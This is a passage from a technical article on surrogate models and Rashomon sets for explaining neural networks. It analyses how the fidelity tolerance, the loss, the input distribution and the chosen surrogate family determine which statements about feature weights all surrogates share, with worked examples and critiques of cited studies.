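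Background knowledge can justify excluding a model that fits well. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, by Zhong, Chen and colleagues, gives domain experts a searchable collection of near-optimal models to choose from. A lender might reject a model in which missed payments reduce the predicted risk of default, because this contradicts what is known about borrowers.

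The same reasoning is risky for a surrogate of a network, because the network may have learned this implausible relationship, and finding such errors is a common reason for studying it. It is better to exclude surrogates based on knowledge about the network itself. If its designers built it so that its output can never fall as a certain input rises, a surrogate with a negative weight on that input is wrong about the network, even if it fits well.

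Disagreement is also useful when someone has to choose a model to deploy. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, treat explanations as a way to tell similarly performing models apart. For them, a model with unusual attributions is a distinct option to accept or reject. An analyst describing an existing network isn't choosing between models, but can still use a surrogate that disagrees with the others to decide which inputs to try next on the network.

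### Accepting 95 per cent agreement

A compromise is to keep statements that hold in at least 95 per cent of the surrogates. At 6 per cent in the two-input example, this restores both "w₁ is positive" and "w₂ is positive", because each holds over about 98.5 per cent of the ellipse. Both are true of the network, so the relaxed rule gives a more informative answer without introducing an error.

However, a percentage of an infinite set has no meaning until the analyst decides how much weight to give each surrogate. The 98.5 per cent figure weights equal areas of the ellipse equally. Even this natural choice can have odd effects when there are many features. Suppose the analyst adds 28 inputs that the network ignores and that are uncorrelated with x₁, x₂ and each other. The table shows the highest tolerance, as a share of the output variance, at which "w₁ is positive" passes each rule.

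| Rule | 2 inputs | 30 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Every surrogate | 5% | 5% |
| 95% of surrogates, by volume | 7.7% | 59% |

The extra inputs are unrelated to x₁ and do not affect the unanimous rule. But very little of a 30-dimensional ellipsoid's volume lies near the extremes of any one weight, so surrogates with a negative w₁ make up a tiny share of it until the tolerance is very loose. At a tolerance of 59 per cent, the statement still passes the 95 per cent rule, although x₁ has a weight of −2.4 in some of the surrogates.

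Near-unanimous statements can also together imply a statement that is not near-unanimous. If x₁ ranks above x₂ in 95 per cent of surrogates and x₂ ranks above x₃ in 95 per cent, both comparisons are guaranteed to hold together in only 90 per cent, so x₁ might rank above x₃ in too few surrogates to qualify. A reader following a path in a Hasse diagram of such comparisons could reach a conclusion that fails the analyst's own rule.

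Checking the claims becomes harder too. One counterexample no longer disproves a statement, and finding the smallest attribution proves one only if all surrogates agree. The analyst usually has to estimate the share of surrogates that agree, using a sample drawn according to the chosen weighting. A sampler designed to find diverse attributions, like that of Li and colleagues, helps find exceptions, but the proportion of exceptions in its output does not estimate the proportion in the full set.

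In ordinary prediction, a Bayesian statistician can get the weighting from the data by giving each model a prior probability and updating it on the noisy outcomes. A network's outputs contain no noise, so a surrogate that does not match them exactly is wrong on some inputs, by a known amount, and there is no corresponding probability that it is the true model. The analyst must therefore choose the weights on other grounds, such as a preference for simpler surrogates or for those with the smallest mismatch, and the 95 per cent figure depends on that preference.

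## How the tolerance decides what counts as shared

In the two-input example, every surrogate has a positive weight on x₁ when the tolerance is 4 per cent of the output variance, but at 6 per cent some do not. The network, the inputs and the surrogate family are the same in both cases, so whether the sign counts as shared depends on the tolerance, which the analyst chooses.

### What a looser tolerance removes

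Raising the tolerance ε can add surrogates to the set but cannot remove any. A statement that all the surrogates share may be false of an added one, so raising ε can remove shared statements. It cannot create new ones, because a statement true of every surrogate in the larger set was already true of every surrogate in the smaller set. Lowering ε can therefore only add shared statements.

| Tolerance | Weight on x₁ | Sum of the weights | Difference, w₁ − w₂ |
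|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.55 to 1.45 | 1.80 to 2.20 | −0.87 to 0.87 |
| 4% | 0.11 to 1.89 | 1.60 to 2.40 | −1.74 to 1.74 |
| 5% | 0 to 2 | 1.55 to 2.45 | −1.95 to 1.95 |
| 25% | −1.24 to 3.24 | 1 to 3 | −4.36 to 4.36 |
| 100% | −3.47 to 5.47 | 0 to 4 | −8.72 to 8.72 |

At a tolerance of exactly 5 per cent, the surrogates 1.9x₂ and 1.9x₁ join the set. The first gives x₁ no weight and the second gives x₂ no weight, so neither input has a positive weight in every surrogate. The sum of the two weights stays positive in every surrogate until the tolerance reaches 100 per cent. The set then includes the surrogate that returns zero for every input, which explains none of the variation in the network's output.

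At zero tolerance only the weights (1, 1) remain, so everything true of them counts as shared, including that the two weights are equal. That conclusion is correct here because the family contains the network's own function. If it did not, the smallest non-empty set would usually contain only the best surrogate, and that surrogate's complete ranking of the features would count as shared. When the tolerance is below the best mismatch m*, the set is empty and every statement about its members is trivially true.

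By contrast, a looser tolerance makes it easier to show that some faithful surrogate has a property. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) advises companies searching for a less discriminatory model to set the highest error tolerance they can, because they need to find only one such model. It adds that they should be comfortable with a model that uses up the whole tolerance, especially if they search by random sampling. Linear surrogates drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid also use up much of the permitted excess mismatch, on average 50 per cent with two inputs and 94 per cent with thirty.

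Raising the tolerance does not always lower average agreement. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on each of five datasets and raised the tolerance from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class, they measured how much their most important features overlapped. The average overlap hardly changed on the two image datasets, and they conclude that the tolerance has limited practical effect on explanations for those datasets.

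That conclusion does not extend to unanimous statements, because one network that differs makes a statement no longer unanimous but barely changes an average over thousands of pairs. The accuracies in the image pools also had standard deviations of only 0.2 to 0.5 points, so a tolerance well below 3 points probably admitted most of the networks already. Apicella and colleagues report the share of test inputs on which at least two networks in the set predict different classes. Loosening the tolerance cannot lower this share, which reached about 50 per cent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

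### Breaking points

The breaking point of a statement is the smallest mismatch of any surrogate that violates it. The statement is unanimous at every tolerance below that point and at none above it. For linear surrogates, suppose that a·w is positive for the best surrogate w*. Setting the lower end of the earlier formula for the range to zero shows that the statement "a·w is positive" breaks at

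m* + (a·w*)² / (aᵀΣ⁻¹a).

For the weight on x₁ this gives 1/5.26 = 0.19, which is 5 per cent of the output variance of 3.8.

As the tolerance rises, a claim that joins two statements with "and" stops being shared by all the surrogates as soon as either statement does. A claim that joins them with "or" remains shared at least until both statements have stopped being shared, and sometimes much longer. For example, "w₁ is positive" and "w₂ is positive" each stop being shared at a tolerance of 5 per cent, but "w₁ or w₂ is positive" remains shared up to 100 per cent.

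### Statistical rules

Many researchers pick a conventional tolerance. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe a 1 to 3 per cent drop in accuracy as typical. In their experiments on counting rule sets, Ciaperoni and colleagues chose thresholds that gave sets of "appropriate size". This choice suits a test of computing speed but doesn't show which models are good.

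Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, call fixed thresholds ad hoc and use a statistical rule instead. They trained 50 networks for each combination of five medical image datasets and four network designs. For each combination, they computed a 95 per cent confidence interval for the lowest error rate, then found the higher error rate whose interval just touches it. Networks with error rates below this threshold count as indistinguishable from the best.

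The tolerance depends heavily on the number of test images. For one design, ResNet50, the best error on 156 breast ultrasound images was 9.6 per cent and the threshold was 21.8 per cent. On 8,825 abdominal CT images, the figures were 5.2 and 6.2 per cent. The choice of statistical test matters too. For another design on the CT images, the interval rule excluded only two of the 50 networks. By McNemar's test, which compares two networks' mistakes on the same images, only 12 per cent of the others were indistinguishable from the best on the test set. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that comparing intervals is conservative and can miss real differences.

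A statistical rule justifies saying that certain models cannot be distinguished using the available data, but it does not establish that a model with more than twice the best error is good enough to learn from. It also works badly for surrogates because the tolerance shrinks as more inputs are generated. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) notes that the excess tolerance is usually of order 1/√n for n test cases, so generating a hundred times as many inputs would cut it to a tenth. Eventually only the best surrogate would pass, as with Fisher and colleagues' guarantee.

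With a finite set of inputs, the tolerance still needs an allowance for sampling error. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* adds this allowance to a tolerance chosen in advance, much as Fisher and colleagues' bound does. This gives a wider set of surrogates, and with high probability, anything they all share also holds for every surrogate in the population set.

### Tolerances based on use

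*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes the choice of tolerance, ε, as "application dependent". In some applications, researchers can measure which tolerance works best. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) uses a set of models to decide which examples people should label next, and recommends choosing the threshold by accuracy on data kept out of training. In its example, accuracy peaks at 0.016. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) scores tolerances by how useful the selected forecasts are for later decisions. Usefulness peaks at an intermediate value and stays within 5 per cent of the peak for tolerances from 0.02 to 0.15.

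An analyst can set the tolerance by starting from the largest harmless error. Suppose a bank can accept a surrogate whose predicted credit scores are off by more than 10 points for at most 1 per cent of applicants. If the surrogate's mean squared error is at most ε, then by Markov's inequality the share of applicants with an error above δ is at most ε/δ². Any surrogate with a mean squared error of at most 0.01 × 10² = 1 squared point therefore meets the bank's requirement.

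When the surrogate has a specific task, this rule is the best justified. But it only justifies using the surrogate's scores, and an explanation may need a closer match to the network. A bank that could use the scores from either of two surrogates still does not know which surrogate's explanation fits the network.

### The utility curve and its elbow

Laberge and colleagues choose the tolerance by looking at how many statements remain. With d features, a single model gives d signs and d(d − 1)/2 comparisons for each case, or d(d + 1)/2 statements in all. Their utility is the share of these that every good model supports, over N cases:

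u(ε) = 2 / (N d(d + 1)) × Σᵢ |{ (j, k) : j ≼ᵢ k }|.

Here j ≼ᵢ k means that, for case i, both features' attributions have settled signs and every good model gives feature j an attribution no larger in magnitude than feature k's. A feature paired with itself meets this condition whenever its sign is settled, so the sum counts settled signs too. The sum leaves out any case where good models disagree about whether the prediction is above or below average.

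The earlier four-input network, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 0.3x₄, has ten possible statements at the input (1, 1, 1, 1), and their breaking points determine the whole curve.

| Tolerance | Unanimous statements | u(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 to 0.99% | 4 signs, 5 comparisons | 0.9 |
| 0.99% to 1.14% | 4 signs, 3 comparisons | 0.7 |
| 1.14% to 2.02% | 3 signs, 2 comparisons | 0.5 |
| 2.02% to 2.41% | 3 signs | 0.3 |
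| 2.41% to 50.7% | 1 sign | 0.1 |

The formula slightly understates agreement. Up to a tolerance of 18.3 per cent, x₁ outweighs x₄ in every surrogate, but the formula drops the comparison at 1.14 per cent because the surrogates no longer agree on the sign of x₄.

Laberge and colleagues look for an "elbow" in the curve, so that a slightly looser tolerance would not overturn the statements they report. In the four-input example, this would mean choosing a tolerance just above 2.41 per cent, which keeps only the sign of x₁. But 0.5 per cent also lies on a flat stretch, and it keeps nine statements out of ten. The shape of the curve is not enough to choose between them, and where it seems to bend depends partly on how far the horizontal axis extends.

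The house-price study plotted utility against tolerance for additive models built from splines of degree 1, 2 and 3, none of which had a significantly lower test error than the others. As the tolerance grew, utility fell fastest for degree 1 and most gradually for degree 2. The study used degree 2 and set the tolerance at an elbow in the curve, 200 dollars above the least-squares loss. It described this difference as negligible for houses priced between 50,000 and 500,000 dollars.

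The 200 dollars presumably refers to root mean squared error, since squared error is not measured in dollars. A small rise in that error permits much larger changes in the predictions. If the best model's error were 30,000 dollars, allowing errors up to 30,200 would admit models whose predictions typically differ from the best model's by √(30,200² − 30,000²), about 3,470 dollars. For the cheapest house, which sold for 52,000 dollars, the good models' predictions actually ranged from 40,000 to 83,000.

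The same arithmetic may explain why degree 1 did worst. Laberge and colleagues had expected the smallest class to show the least disagreement. They suspect that its poorer fit to the training data let in worse models at the same excess. The permitted difference grows roughly with the square root of the best model's error, which supports their suspicion.

### Selecting for agreement

Utility never rises as ε grows, so an analyst who maximised it would always pick the tightest tolerance. Looking for an elbow avoids that extreme, but the analyst still sets the standard for a good model after seeing which conclusions it would permit. In the running example, an analyst who wants to report that x₁ has a positive weight can choose 4 per cent, and one who wants to deny that its sign is known can choose 6 per cent. Both can truthfully say that they consulted every surrogate within their tolerance.

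The choice of spline degree carries the same risk. Laberge and colleagues had three model classes of similar accuracy and picked the one in which agreement declined most slowly. A statement that holds in all good degree-2 models may fail in a degree-1 or degree-3 model that predicts about as well. Reporting only what holds in all three classes would remove the advantage gained by picking the most favorable class, but would probably leave fewer statements to report.

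Fixing the tolerance before computing any explanations is a simple safeguard. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a study of language models' reasoning, used a different kind of tolerance, the amount a measure of uncertainty could rise between steps and still count as falling. The study registered 0.01 in advance, with 0, 0.05 and 0.10 as alternatives. Changing the value moved the result by at most 1.88 percentage points.

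The study cautions against treating identical results at different tolerances as evidence of robustness. With only five sampled answers per step, the uncertainty measure could take few distinct values, at least 0.0152 apart, so all tolerances below that gap had to give the same results. The same problem can arise when analysts compare trees by the share of matching decisions. On 200 test inputs, that share changes in steps of 0.5 percentage points, so tolerances of 1.1 and 1.4 per cent admit the same trees.

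### Inputs and loss as hidden tolerances

Fidelity is usually an average, so a surrogate can meet the tolerance while being badly wrong about some group of inputs. Suppose that in the two-input example x₁ exceeds x₂ by 1.5 in 5 per cent of cases, while x₁ + x₂ varies in this group as it does elsewhere, and the overall variances and correlation are unchanged. The surrogates (1.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.4) then have the same overall mismatch as before, 0.032, which is within the 1 per cent tolerance of 0.038. But in this group the first is always 0.6 too high and the second 0.6 too low, so each has a mismatch of 0.36, more than nine times the tolerance.

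Measuring fidelity on the subgroup alone, with the same numerical tolerance, changes what the surrogates share.

| | Fidelity on all cases | Fidelity on the subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on x₁ at 1% | 0.55 to 1.45 | 0.84 to 1.16 |
| w₁ − w₂ at 1% | −0.87 to 0.87 | −0.26 to 0.26 |
| Breaking point of "w₁ is positive" | 5% | 37% |

In general, if a group makes up a share p of the inputs, its mismatch can be as large as ε/p. The extreme case is a single prediction. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for forecasts made at T starting times and H steps ahead. If the average absolute error is at most L, the total error is at most THL, and all of it could come from one forecast. Two good models can therefore differ by up to 2THL on that forecast. With 1,000 forecasts and an average error of 1, they could differ by up to 2,000.

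Requiring fidelity in each group separately makes the test stricter, and there may be no surrogate that passes. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) studies models trained for several clients, such as hospitals, that keep their data separate. Two models belong to the same set if they perform similarly for at least a fraction t of the clients. When t is high, the set may be empty, which, according to the paper, is a sign that the clients' data are incompatible.

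Hsu and colleagues calculate how much extra tolerance is enough to offset a change in the inputs. When loss is the share of wrong classifications and two datasets of n cases differ in at most K of them, every model that passes on one at tolerance ε passes on the other at ε + 2K/n. Half of the increase covers the change in the model's own loss, and the other half covers the change in the best model's loss. A surrogate is compared with a perfect match instead, and that benchmark stays fixed, so an increase of K/n is enough. A statement that first fails at 5 per cent disagreement therefore holds up to at least 3 per cent after the analyst replaces 2 per cent of the inputs.

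They also prove that every model within ε/2 of the best stays within ε when the input distribution shifts, provided that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a measure of how much they differ, is at most ε²/8. For ε = 0.02 and one normally distributed input, this allows the mean to shift by only a hundredth of a standard deviation. Larger shifts may also be harmless, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

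Models with similar average scores can also perform very differently on stress tests, which use deliberately chosen or altered inputs. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's paper, reports that when this variation is large, averaging the models can work less well than using the best one. It argues for thinking harder about how to set up the problem. For surrogates, that includes deciding which inputs the explanation must cover before computing what the surrogates share.

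Changing the loss can alter the set even at zero tolerance. Suppose a lender approves an application when the network's output is positive, and the analyst measures how often a surrogate reaches a different decision. The weights (1, 1) and (100, 100) both match every decision, so the surrogates no longer share an upper limit on the sum of the weights, though the two weights are still equal in every surrogate. If the inputs are jointly normal, "w₁ is positive" stops being shared when the tolerance reaches 7.2 per cent disagreement. The surrogate that violates it is again a multiple of x₂, which had a mismatch of 5 per cent under squared error.

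### Reporting breaking points

An analyst who publishes a breaking point for each statement does not have to defend a single ε. At a tolerance of 4 per cent, "w₁ is positive" and "w₁ + w₂ is positive" both count as shared, but their breaking points are 5 and 100 per cent, so a slightly looser tolerance would rule out only the first. Readers can apply their own tolerance, and the analyst has less opportunity to choose one that suits a favoured conclusion.

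Some existing methods already provide most of what is needed to find a statement's breaking point. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* lists trees in ascending order of their objective value, so the first tree that contradicts the statement gives its breaking point on that scale. If the search stops before finding one, the last tree's value is a lower bound. Fisher and colleagues compute an envelope that bounds model reliance at every ε and is tightest near the value of interest. Because the envelope is conservative, a breaking point read from it may be too low but not too high. A sampler can miss surrogates that contradict the statement, so its estimate of the breaking point may be too high.

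As with a range, the tolerance at which a statement breaks should be reported with m*. If the best linear surrogate already has a mismatch of 30 per cent, a surrogate only slightly worse than the best contradicts a statement that breaks at 35 per cent, so the statement is less durable than the 35 per cent figure alone may suggest.

A statement with a low breaking point can still be true. If the network computes 1.01x₁ + 0.99x₂, x₁ has the larger weight, but that statement breaks at about 0.0005 per cent of the output variance. Correlation lowers breaking points, just as it widens ranges. For x₁ + x₂, the statement that w₁ is positive breaks at (1 − ρ)/2 of the output variance.

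A breaking point does not show how many surrogates violate the statement just beyond it, or by how much, so the range at a few tolerances is still worth reporting. The breaking point also depends only on surrogates in the chosen family, and a model of another kind might contradict the statement at a much lower mismatch.

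## Agreement that comes from the surrogate family

Some statements hold for every surrogate, no matter how loose the tolerance, because no member of the surrogate family can violate them. The surrogates would agree on such a statement whatever network the analyst fitted them to, so their agreement is not evidence about the network being studied.

### Additive surrogates and a missing interaction

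Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. An additive surrogate has the form g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) plus a constant, where g₁ and g₂ can be any curves. A given change in x₁ shifts the surrogate's output by the same amount at every value of x₂, so the surrogate cannot contain an interaction.

Suppose a network computes f = x₁ + x₂ + 0.3x₁x₂, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. Its output variance is 2.09, with 1 from each input and 0.09 from the product. With either input fixed, the product averages zero over the other, so no curve in a single input can reproduce any part of it. The best additive surrogate is therefore x₁ + x₂, with a mismatch of 0.09 and an R² of 0.957.

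Many analysts would accept that fit. But when x₁ rises by 1, the network's output rises by 1.6 if x₂ is 2 and by only 0.4 if x₂ is −2, while the surrogate's rises by 1 in both cases.

The table compares the additive family with a family that adds a product term, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂. Tolerances are shares of the output variance.

| Tolerance | Additive surrogates that pass | Range of w₁₂ in the second family |
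|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 0.16 to 0.44 |
| 4% | none | 0.01 to 0.59 |
| 5% | some, all without an interaction | −0.02 to 0.62 |
| 10% | some, all without an interaction | −0.16 to 0.76 |

At a tolerance of 4.3 per cent, the surrogates in the second family stop agreeing that the interaction is positive. The first additive surrogate passes at the same tolerance, because x₁ + x₂ belongs to both families. At 5 per cent, an analyst who used only additive surrogates would find that they all agree the inputs don't interact. If the analyst included the product term, the surrogates that pass at 5 per cent would disagree about whether the inputs interact.

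Four queries to the network are enough to expose the error. For any additive function, g(1, 1) − g(1, −1) − g(−1, 1) + g(−1, −1) is zero, and for this network it is 1.2. Before fitting anything, it also helps to check whether any member of the family could violate the statement. If none could, the statement is an assumption, and the analyst should report it as one.

### Sparsity, splits and shared inputs

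A penalty on complexity can force agreement even when the family is broad. Suppose a network has 21 uncorrelated, standardised inputs and computes 2x₁ plus 0.1 times each of the other twenty. A lasso that minimises half the mean squared mismatch plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights shrinks every weight by λ and sets any weight no larger than λ to zero. At λ = 0.12 it keeps only x₁ and reaches an R² of about 0.95. On large samples every refit keeps only x₁, so the other inputs have a selection share of zero. Yet when all the inputs equal 1, those twenty together contribute 2 to the network's output, as much as x₁ does.

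Decision trees produce a different kind of agreement, because each split compares one input with a cut-off and the output is constant between cut-offs. Take a network that returns its one input, which is uniform between 0 and 1. A tree with three levels of splits reaches an R² of 0.984. On large samples the first split always falls very close to 0.5, even though the network's output rises steadily through that point. The cut-off comes from the distribution of the inputs, so if they ran from 0 to 2, the first split would be at 1.

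Small trees can also add interactions that the network lacks. A three-leaf tree that uses two inputs must split on one at the top and on the other in only one branch. The second input then affects the tree's output only for some values of the first, even if the network computes x₁ + x₂.

Surrogates can agree by accident if the analyst fits them all to the same inputs. For the network x₁ + x₂ + 0.3x₁x₂, the best linear surrogate has equal weights. But in a sample of 50 inputs, the product term correlates slightly with x₁ and x₂ by chance, and the fitted weights typically differ by about 0.1. Least squares and a lightly penalised regression would usually give the same input the larger weight on that sample. Drawing fresh inputs for each surrogate removes this source of agreement, and running the network on them usually takes little compute.

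### Trees and linear models with the same predictions

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measures how much the model family, or "hypothesis class", affects explanations on real data. For each of 24 datasets, the study trained a logistic regression and four tree-based models: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest. It then compared how each pair of models ranked the features by Shapley value, using only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class (68 per cent on average).

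| Pair | Comparisons | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two tree-based models | 56,106 | 0.676 |
| Tree-based model and logistic regression | 37,404 | 0.415 |
| All pairs | 93,510 | 0.572 |

The correlation was below 0.5, the study's threshold for substantial disagreement, in 35.4 per cent of comparisons. That rate depends on the mix of models, since six of the ten possible pairs consist of two tree-based models. The rate was 55.6 per cent for pairs of a tree-based model and the logistic regression, which implies about 22 per cent for pairs of two tree-based models if both figures cover the same comparisons.

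The choice of surrogate family can determine what an auditor sees. XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income class for each of 200 people in a census dataset. The main features in the attributions for XGBoost were marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression were education, sex and age. An auditor who saw only the XGBoost attributions might have found no reason to investigate sex.

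A further experiment added neural networks and showed that belonging to the same family doesn't guarantee agreement. Pairs of linear models had a mean correlation of 0.827 and pairs of tree-based models 0.717, but pairs of neural networks reached only 0.552, barely above the 0.509 to 0.525 for pairs from different families. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed had also found, in *Agree to Disagree*, that networks with identical architectures can produce distinct explanations when trained differently.

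The study is a preprint by a single author, and several of its results support less than it claims. It counts predictions as equal if the class labels match, so two models could count as agreeing even if one gave a defendant a 55 per cent risk of reoffending and the other 99 per cent. Surrogates that closely match a network's numerical output might disagree less. The study also computed Shapley values with one algorithm for the tree-based models and another for logistic regression. These algorithms can treat absent features differently, which may explain part of the gap between families. Using LIME for all the models on five datasets shrank the gap from 0.261 to 0.078.

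Thackshanaramana considers a controlled comparison on identical training data the central result. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. But the study used default settings, and by default XGBoost gives every tree all the columns of the data. *XGBoost Parameters*, the documentation for a variant called Federated XGBoost, lists the same default for rows. Without random sampling of rows or columns, a new seed probably reproduced the same model. XGBoost and LightGBM, which are different models, had a correlation of 0.734 in the main study, a fairer benchmark for agreement within the family.

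The preprint also states a theorem that if the true relationship contains an interaction, tree-based models will agree with each other more than with linear models, even with unlimited data. The proof does not establish this. Its lemma on trees gives their attributions only approximately. Another step relies on the argument that tree-based models with equal predictions converge to the same function and therefore to the same attributions. That argument is not specific to trees, so it would also show that a tree and a linear model with equal predictions have the same attributions.

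An interaction also doesn't always change a ranking. In the network x₁ + x₂ + 0.3x₁x₂, Shapley values divide the product equally, giving attributions of x₁ + 0.15x₁x₂ and x₂ + 0.15x₁x₂. Their difference is x₁ − x₂, the same as in the surrogate x₁ + x₂. If the comparison uses signed attributions, as the preprint's code does, the two inputs rank in the same order for the network and the surrogate everywhere.

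The remaining evidence is the gap in the main study, which was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. This gap is good evidence that surrogate families differ in their explanations, but a weak basis for estimating by how much.

For individual cases, Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, the mean rank correlation over all pairs of k models that predict the same class:

R(x) = 2 / (k(k − 1)) × Σ ρ(φᵢ(x), φⱼ(x)).

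The study computed the score from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. The probability of agreement was 89.2 per cent when the score was above 0.7 and 34.1 per cent when it was below 0.5. The thresholds come from the same datasets as this test, and the preprint describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees.

The score can also hide disagreement between families. If the six pairs of tree-based models all had a correlation of 0.95 and the four pairs with logistic regression had 0.35, the score would be 0.71. The preprint would class that explanation as stable, although the only linear model disagrees substantially with all four others. Separate averages for pairs within families and pairs between families would show this disagreement.

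### Evidence that agreement is informative

Some researchers treat agreement as a sign that explanations are reliable. *Can we Agree?* tested whether agreement grows with the amount of training data. For each of five datasets, the study chose the best three configurations from 17 types of model and trained them on samples that doubled in size, starting at 16 cases. It then measured how similar each model's Shapley importances were to a consensus, defined as the three models' average importances at the largest sample size.

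| Dataset | Models | Correlation between sample size and similarity to the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham heart study | naive Bayes, linear and quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.875 |
| Diabetes | support vector machine, Gaussian process, extra trees | 0.862 |
| COMPAS | CatBoost, gradient boosting, AdaBoost | 0.766 |
| German Credit | Gaussian process, extra trees, naive Bayes | 0.334 |
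| Student | XGBoost, CatBoost, decision tree | −0.096 |

The first three correlations are statistically significant. On the student data, the models already agreed closely at small sample sizes. On German Credit, no model predicted much better than chance. The study recommends distrusting explanations based on fewer than about 100 cases. It also found that models trained on very little data can agree closely while predicting poorly.

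More data reduces accidental differences between models, but this design can't detect an error they share, because the consensus is computed from the models themselves and would include it. Each model also supplies a third of the consensus it approaches, so some of the convergence is built in. On the Framingham data, where the correlation was highest, all three models assume features are normally distributed within each class. The COMPAS models are all boosted trees. The diabetes result is more persuasive because its models are two kernel methods and an ensemble of trees.

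As the sample grows, additive surrogates fitted to x₁ + x₂ + 0.3x₁x₂ all approach x₁ + x₂. They agree more and more closely, but the error from leaving out the interaction stays the same.

Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, make a stronger claim for agreement among different kinds of surrogate. They studied Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents move when too many of their neighbours differ from them. They fitted 16 surrogates to five runs of the simulation at each of 50 settings and compared the surrogates' Shapley importances. They argue that if diverse surrogates independently reach similar predictions and explanations, it is "highly unlikely" that all of them reflect the same artefact.

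The surrogates formed two clusters, of six and ten models, rather than converging in this way. In the smaller cluster, the residents' intolerance mainly determined whether the simulation settled down, and population density mainly determined how spread out the residents were. The larger cluster gave more weight to local effects, such as density's influence on whether the simulation settled. Accuracy does not fully explain the split, since a polynomial model in the larger cluster predicted the spread of residents with an error of 7.84, lower than the 8.22 of a Gaussian process in the smaller one.

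Saves and colleagues also found that pairs of surrogates with similar predictions tended to have similar explanations, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.92 depending on the measures. Shared bias could produce this pattern too, since two surrogates with the same limitation would tend to make the same errors and give the same attributions. The surrogates were not independent, because they were all trained on the same 50 settings and one neural network also used slopes estimated by the Gaussian process.

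The decisive check would compare the surrogates' attributions with the simulator's own, but the paper treats the simulator's attributions as too computationally demanding to obtain. It concedes that most of its explanations describe the surrogate more than the Schelling model. An analyst who can query a neural network with little compute can often make this comparison.

### The effective number of surrogates

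A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra surrogates. Suppose n surrogates estimate the same quantity with errors of equal variance, and any two errors have a correlation of r. Averaging the estimates multiplies that variance by r + (1 − r)/n, the same factor as in Paillard and colleagues' result on averaging models. With m independent surrogates the factor would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of surrogates,

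m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Error correlation | 20 surrogates | 100 surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At r = 0.5, twenty surrogates count as about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise this above 2, since the limit is 1/r. Additive surrogates are an extreme case when the quantity is the strength of an interaction. They all make the same error on any given network, so across networks with different interactions r is 1, and any number of them counts as one.

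The correlation r in the formula is between errors, not between attributions. Accurate surrogates have similar attributions because they are all close to the truth, so the rank correlations in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* cannot be used as estimates of r. Estimating r requires cases where the analyst knows the right answer. Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about when models that share assumptions count as independent.

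The formula describes an average, so unanimous statements need a separate calculation. Suppose a shared bias has a 5 per cent chance of making every surrogate wrong about a statement, and that otherwise each is wrong independently with probability 0.2. The chance that all n surrogates are wrong is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ, which is 8.8 per cent for two surrogates and 5.03 per cent for five. Adding more surrogates cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

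### Using several families

Adding a surrogate from a new family usually helps more than adding another from a family already included. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.9 within a family and 0.3 between families. Ten surrogates from one family are then equivalent to about 1.1 independent surrogates. Five from each of two families are equivalent to about 1.6, and one from each of ten families to about 2.7.

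Models built with different algorithms can still belong to the same family. Thackshanaramana tested six linear models with various losses and penalties. Their attributions had mean correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with each other, but only 0.39 to 0.47 with those of tree-based models. None of the six can represent an interaction between the original features, so using all of them would not test whether such an interaction exists.

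When the analyst combines several families, a statement remains forced only if every member of every family satisfies it. The most useful family to add is therefore one that could contradict the statement, such as a family with a product term when the question is about interactions. At least one member of the new family must also fit the network within the tolerance. Otherwise the family adds nothing to the set and leaves the apparent agreement unchanged.

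### Training for diversity

An analyst can also look for surrogates that disagree, for example by minimising their mismatch minus a multiple of the distance between their attributions. In the two-input example with a 1 per cent tolerance, this would push a pair of linear surrogates towards the weights (1.44, 0.56) and (0.56, 1.44), whereas independent fits to large samples would all end up near (1, 1).

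Training surrogates to disagree explores a family more thoroughly, but the surrogates remain within that family. Additive surrogates trained this way will have different curves but still no interactions between inputs. The training must also reward disagreement in the explanation of interest, because surrogates with different outputs can still lead to the same answer to the analyst's question.

### Planting a known structure

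A more direct test is to build a network with a known property and check whether the surrogate family can reveal it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design to study attribution methods. They trained networks on three versions of an image-classification task: one without watermarks, one with translucent watermarks that depended on the class, and one with watermarks unrelated to the class. A method that responds only to informative features should treat the last two versions differently.

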